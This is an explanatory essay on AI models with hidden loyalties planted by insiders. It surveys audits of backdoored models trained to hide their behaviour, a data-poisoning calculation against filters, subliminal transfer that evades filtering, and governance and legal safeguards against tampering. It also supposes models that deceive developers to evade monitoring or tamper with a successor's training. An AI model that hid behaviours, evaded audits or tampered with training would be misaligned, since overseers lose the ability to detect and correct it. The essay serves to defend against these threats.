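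*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the auditors succeeded after finding the training data that had planted the objective, although people often cite the exercise as a success for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The objective was also easier to detect than a narrow loyalty would be. A replica of the model had 52 habits that served the objective, many of which could show up in ordinary conversations.

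In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time.

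The best tool raised that to 58%. It gave the model varied fragments of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, which can draw out material the model has learned to hide when replying as an assistant. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but many commercial chatbots don't allow it. The tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well, and on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, they made the investigator perform slightly worse. One of these tools pushed models towards honesty but made them confess to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

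On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was again Claude Haiku 4.5. The much stronger models of late 2026 might make better use of the same tools.

### Reading the model from the inside

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes an altered model describe what it has learned. To build it, they needed the weights and hundreds of other altered copies of the same base model, each with a known behaviour. In tests that probably predate a repair to some of the *AuditBench* models, an investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, against 53% with the next-best tool. The replica of Anthropic's 2025 model described 16 of its 52 habits with the add-on and only two without it. Even with the add-on, it never stated the objective behind them.

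The training data helps here too. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built a similar add-on using only the suspect model and the data that had altered it. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they planted, including some that Shenoy's version missed.

Another approach looks for signs of lying in the model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested such a detector on eight models with hidden goals and found that it typically scored a lie about the goal above an honest answer 91% of the time. Asking the models to report on themselves worked equally well. On a model that hid its mathematical ability, several versions of the detector reached only 60–64%, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor also has to ask about the hidden goal before the model can lie about it.

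Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid having to know what to ask. They take a reference model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Then they give both models many new prompts and calculate

score of a prompt = sum over layers of (difference between the two models' internal activity)

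The reference has learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden part, so a high score suggests that the prompt is close to a trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, those prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A second model favoured redistribution only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. This behaviour is closer to a real political loyalty, and its signal was far weaker, at 7 standard deviations. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored almost 4.

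Training a model to evade this method also weakened the backdoor. But most of the test models had about 7 billion weights. The auditor also needs prompts that come near the hidden topic and a reference model without the loyalty. At a frontier company, an earlier saved copy of the model could already contain the loyalty, so another developer's model might be a safer reference.

An auditor with the model files may not need a reference to find backdoors with a fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. It extracts fragments of training data from the model, then checks which ones make the model's output unusually predictable or dominate its attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner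 detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights and says it has more trouble when a trigger leads to varied outputs. A loyalty that adapts to each conversation would be even harder to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

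### How serious is the threat now?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* urges technical researchers to make the problem a priority. It argues that people can already train loyalties that evade black-box audits, that Grok, a deployed frontier model, has searched for Musk's views before answering political questions, and that defenders have something definite to look for because every loyalty has a principal. Grok's searches are weak evidence of deliberate planting, since they probably had an innocent cause. Without them, the case rests on small experimental models and on how much harm a loyal frontier model could do.

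Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that attacks that plant a hidden loyalty become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build. In October 2025, Banerjee argued in *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* that a loyalty planted in a model of that time would gain an attacker nothing valuable. That view was reasonable then, but it is less reassuring now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

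An attacker may also fail to give the model the loyalty he wants. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that he has to instill one specific goal and be confident that it took hold, which is a version of the problem honest developers have not solved. He also risks his career and freedom. The same essay says these risks may not deter everyone, since some people might accept a high risk of failure for a chance to control a very powerful system.

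Kwon expects a general loyalty to need much more training data than a simple backdoor. A commenter on his essay strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert supporter would behave, so training would only have to activate that behaviour. Kwon accepted that the model has learned this but still thinks it is harder to make it pursue the goal consistently. Lamerton and Roger's experiment used 60,000 examples, which favours Kwon's view, although they weren't trying to find the smallest number that works.

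A hidden loyalty is also harder to plant when more people have to cooperate. ByteDance alleges that a single intern disrupted a training project for weeks, but spoiling a model is much easier than giving it a precise hidden goal that survives later training and safety tests. If an attacker needed help from several teams, any of them could report the plan. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that this protection is likely to weaken, because control of the best systems could narrow to a few executives or officials, who could use AI for work that now requires human staff.

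These results from small models may not hold for frontier models, which might conceal a loyalty much better than a model with 32 billion weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training, as theirs were, may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. However, Shenoy and colleagues found that their add-on's accuracy rose with model size, from 38% at 0.6 billion weights to 77% at 14 billion.

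### Where did the data come from?

Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests inadequate and recommend combining tests of a model's internals with audits of its training data. The experiments mostly support them, but an important exception is Phantom Transfer, a 2026 study described by Kwon. Researchers took answers from a model instructed to love the United Kingdom and removed every overt reference to the country, but other models trained on those answers still came to favour the UK. Filtering the answers with an AI judge that was given an exact description of the attack did not prevent this, and neither did rewriting every example. Questioning the finished models, which is a black-box test, worked better at least some of the time.

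Favouring a country is very different from covertly working for it, and nobody knows whether harmless-looking data can teach a model to do the latter. But the study shows that reading the data isn't enough. A company also needs a record of where each batch came from, who added it and how they produced it (its provenance). The answers in Phantom Transfer looked innocent, but an accurate record would have shown that they came from a model instructed to love the UK.

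A provenance record can use the same hashes and outside copies as a change log. If a test of the finished model gives an odd result, auditors can use the record to trace the relevant examples to a person or a supplier. An insider can still lie about how he produced a batch, but the company could make that harder by generating the data on its own servers, which would automatically record the model and instructions used. Kwon thinks most frontier companies are still closer to relying on tests of the finished model than to having complete, tamper-proof records of their data.

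The record should also cover the written principles that some companies use to grade answers during training. Kwon warns that someone who altered these principles might not need to plant many examples. One changed sentence could influence millions of graded answers, but a reviewer could read the whole document in an afternoon.

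## What would protect a frontier model from the people who run it?

The imaginary benefit office scores 10,000 claimants, and an insider who alters its rules can harm only them. A frontier developer serves millions of people from one model, so changing one sentence in a system prompt can affect all of them within hours. Few employees can alter the weights, so tampering with them would leave few suspects but also few possible witnesses. The company's leaders can usually waive rules that everyone else must follow.

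AI agents now write much of these companies' code, which makes it harder to tell who made a change. Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that AI wrote everything he contributed in December 2025. If an engineer tells an agent to edit a training script and another copy of the same model approves the edit, the log shows two accounts, though only one human made a decision. A loyalty hidden in that model would also affect both the edit and the review. The log should at least record which employee instructed the agent, and a human or a model from another developer should review edits to weights, training data and prompts.

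Banerjee and Aarne add that the attacker could be the agent itself. A model that picked up unintended goals in training might tamper with its successor's training.

### Guarding the training run

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each release, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed weights match the approved checkpoint. A log would also record which tests the company ran and how it intended the model to behave. They recommend that several people authorise edits to the training data too.

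A model is harder to protect during training than afterward, because its weights change at every step and there is no approved hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at every step, but they concede that storage would be a bottleneck. A trillion weights at two bytes each take 2 terabytes, so snapshots of 100,000 steps would fill 200 petabytes. Saving every thousandth step would need only 200 terabytes, but investigators would have no record of the weights in between.

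The filters that screen training data need protection too, since an insider who weakens a filter can let poisoned examples through without adding any himself. The report suggests slipping known bad examples into the data to check that the filter catches them. Someone outside the filtering team should choose these examples, or an insider could weaken the filter for everything else. The report also recommends dividing the filters among teams so that no ordinary employee understands all of them. According to the report, this would concentrate knowledge of the whole pipeline in a few people, and their colleagues would find it hard to check their work.

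Even a very good filter leaves room for an attack. Anthropic researchers planted a simple backdoor using 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, in models of up to 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne apply that figure to a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply

287,000 / (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens

or about one token in 350,000. If the filter removes 99%, 29 million are enough. A loyalty may need far more poison than a simple backdoor, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. But the calculation also assumes that the filter catches the attacker's examples at its usual rate, and an insider who knows how it works could write examples that it nearly always misses.

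For the model itself, the report recommends running automated tests at every checkpoint instead of only at the end. If a slant first appears at one checkpoint, investigators can concentrate on the data the company used since the previous one. This testing costs little compared with training, but current tests often miss a narrow loyalty.

The most useful recommendation may be for the US government to fund exercises in which security firms try to poison a model. The attackers would work on a replica of the training system, because attacking a real run could ruin it. They would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages each round until the company learned how much protection it needed to stop them. The exercises would measure how often the company detects an attack, which a list of controls does not. It would make sense to give one attacker an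 executive's powers, such as the right to approve exceptions.

### RAND's levels and the difference between theft and tampering

Banerjee and Aarne would base their standards on the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND that deals mainly with theft. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and their proposal uses the top three levels, which assume these attackers:

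| Security level | Attackers the company should be able to stop | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal hackers, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers, including many intelligence agencies | About 100 | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 | Up to $1 billion |

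Many defences, such as cutting the number of people who can reach the weights, help against both theft and tampering. Limiting outgoing traffic slows theft, because a thief has to copy the weights out of the company's network. At one megabyte per second, copying 2 terabytes takes 23 days. But the limit doesn't stop an insider from adding a sentence of about 100 bytes to the system prompt, since no data has to leave the network.

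The two aims can also conflict. RAND advises companies to keep copies of the weights on a small number of guarded systems. Banerjee and Aarne want copies of the training data in several distant places, so that an attacker who alters one copy can't alter them all. But each extra copy gives a thief another target. A company can avoid part of this conflict by distributing hashes instead of the files themselves, although it can't restore a damaged file from its hash.

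The levels rank attackers by money and staff, but a chief executive needs little of either to alter the company's model. Level 3 includes disgruntled employees, on the assumption that the company's leaders want to stop them. A company could meet level 5 against foreign spies and still be unable to resist an order from its chief executive.

### What have developers promised?

Developers' published commitments have also focused on theft. In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* stated its security targets as RAND levels and presented them as protection against someone copying the weights.

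When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter security. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company said it had improved its procedures for managing changes. But the policy behind these measures did not require them to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or could request more access. Those employees could tamper most easily. Requiring two people to authorise access is also weaker than requiring two people to approve each change, because an engineer who has been let in could alter more than the colleague expected.

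Companies have made weaker commitments about system prompts. xAI's framework doesn't specify who must approve a change. Anthropic publishes system prompts, but users can't confirm that its servers run them. Banerjee and Aarne's proposed standard would require companies to prove to each user which model version and system prompt produced an answer.

### What the law says about insiders

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers an engineer who edits the weights without permission, but a leader with the power to approve an edit can argue that it was authorised. The requirement does not mention system prompts or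 routers, and the company decides how strong the protection should be.

The law's rules on honesty may do more to restrain leaders. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Leaders who want to drop a two-person rule that the framework describes therefore have to announce it or break the law. They could avoid this by describing the rule vaguely, or by redacting it to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, because the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million under that term.

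The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But unauthorised modification of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If colleagues caught an engineer planting a loyalty in a model before its release, the company would not have to report it as an unauthorised modification.

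Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists another kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", so a loyal model that evaded monitoring in ordinary use might qualify, but the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 almost certainly would not.

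New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The National Law Review reported that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 listed critical failures of controls among its reportable incidents, including failures of "controls limiting ability to modify a frontier model". Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

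The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that it repeats California's phrase about internal and external parties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that modification of the weights now counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Hochul's concern about vagueness was reasonable, since companies might have disagreed about which failures were critical. But regulators lost a way to learn about tampering before it hurt anyone. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and might ask for some of this information again.

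The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. It gives the most detail on insiders. Companies that sign must say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists these measures, among others:

- background checks on people who have, or might reasonably get, "read or write access" to unreleased weights
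- a review, at least every six months, of who and what may reach the weights
- training for staff on how to recognise and report insider threats
- "checking training data for indications of tampering"
- "periodic personnel integrity testing"

A company may replace any of the listed security measures with something else that achieves the same objective. None of these measures requires a second person to approve a change to the weights. The security commitment lists the risks as unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so protection against alteration comes mainly from the measures aimed at insiders.

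The code's reporting rules come closer to binding leaders. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including its system prompt and the principles it should follow. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must update the report before releasing the change. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it. A chief executive who ordered a dangerous hidden loyalty would therefore have to disclose it or deceive a regulator. But the company writes the report, and a report that omitted the order would look complete.

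### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators with enough access don't have to rely on a company's own report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

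OpenAI followed in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR has less power than bank examiners, who work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices. It works at Anthropic by agreement and can only publish what it finds. Its access still seems to make a difference. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

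When METR estimated in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the estimate. The same could happen with evidence of tampering, which would often involve confidential prompts or training methods.

METR did not search for tampering in either of its reviews. To do that, evaluators would need to read the change log whenever they wanted, pick servers at random and compare their files with the manifest, and keep their own copies of the log's hashes. The company could also agree in advance that it may redact the details of a changed setting but not the fact that a server failed the check. Without that agreement, leaders who ordered a change might be able to redact the only public sign of it.

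### Employees as witnesses

Employees are more likely than visiting evaluators to see an improper order. California's law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations of the law or serious dangers. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. An engineer who edits system prompts might fall outside that group, although the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. According to ZwillGen, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees from January 2027.

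The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter thought existing protection for whistleblowers was too limited. They asked the AI Office for a dedicated channel that would accept anonymous reports, and the office opened one in November 2025.

These protections work best when the order breaks a law or a published commitment. They are much weaker for an employee who objects to a hidden change that breaks neither. More precise frameworks would help whistleblowers as well as regulators, because an employee could point to the sentence the company had violated.

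A criminal case at OpenAI has drawn attention to how much employees can learn. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a listening device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on the product team, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he had no authority to enter the room. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

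Alfozan pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). His lawyer says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November and that prosecutors have since asked the court to revoke it.

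The case is about eavesdropping, and nobody has accused Alfozan of altering a model. If the allegations are true, an employee could get at sensitive discussions without special access to the company's computers. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can reach.

Limiting which employees can see the prompts, the data and the change log would help keep secrets, but it could make tampering harder to notice because there would be fewer possible witnesses. A company could reduce this conflict by letting very few people change the model and many more read the change log. Some entries would still be too sensitive to share widely, and for those the company would depend more on its evaluators.

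### Cost, speed and surveillance

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes". Second approvals are probably among the cheaper ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a company makes 200 changes a week to its live prompts, weights and routers, and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each. The reviews would take 100 hours, about the working week of two or three full-time employees. Recording every training step or repeating whole training runs would cost far more, so it makes sense to start with approvals and logs.

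Approvals could also slow emergency repairs, such as the one Grok needed in July 2025. A company could let any engineer on duty restore the last approved version without a second person's approval, because two people have already approved that version. But old versions can be dangerous, as Grok's restored instructions apparently were, so the manifest should mark withdrawn versions and the servers should block them from loading.

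Staff have good reason to dislike some of the other measures. To test integrity, an employer might stage a request to break a rule and see who agrees. Software that scans employees' messages for signs of disloyalty could also help leaders identify a whistleblower. Recording changes to the model is less intrusive than recording employees' private behaviour, and gives more direct evidence of tampering. Background checks seem easier to justify for the few people who can alter the weights than for everyone in the building.

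### Can anything bind a chief executive?

An internal rule can't bind a chief executive who can dismiss the people enforcing it. The EU code tries to deal with this by presuming that a company has divided responsibility properly if a board committee or similar body oversees the risks and the executive who monitors them doesn't also run research or products. That executive may still report to the chief executive, so the protection depends heavily on the board.

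Boards have the formal power to remove a chief executive but may be unable to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and agreed to take him back within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The episode shows that a board needs the staff's support to use this power. The dispute was not about tampering, however, and proof that a chief executive had secretly altered a model might turn the staff against him.

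The board could have a technical check on the chief executive in addition to the power of dismissal. The servers could load only components listed on a manifest signed with two keys, one of them held by someone whom only the board can dismiss. The chief executive could not then release a changed model with a single order to an engineer. He would have to persuade that keyholder or get engineers to rebuild the software that checks the signatures, and either would create more witnesses. Outside evaluators should check that software too.

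Large customers can protect themselves without relying on any one company's controls. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have the models check each other's work. An executive who corrupted his own company's model would then risk being exposed by a rival's model. This would work less well if both companies had trained on the same poisoned data, or if one had trained its model on output from the other's.
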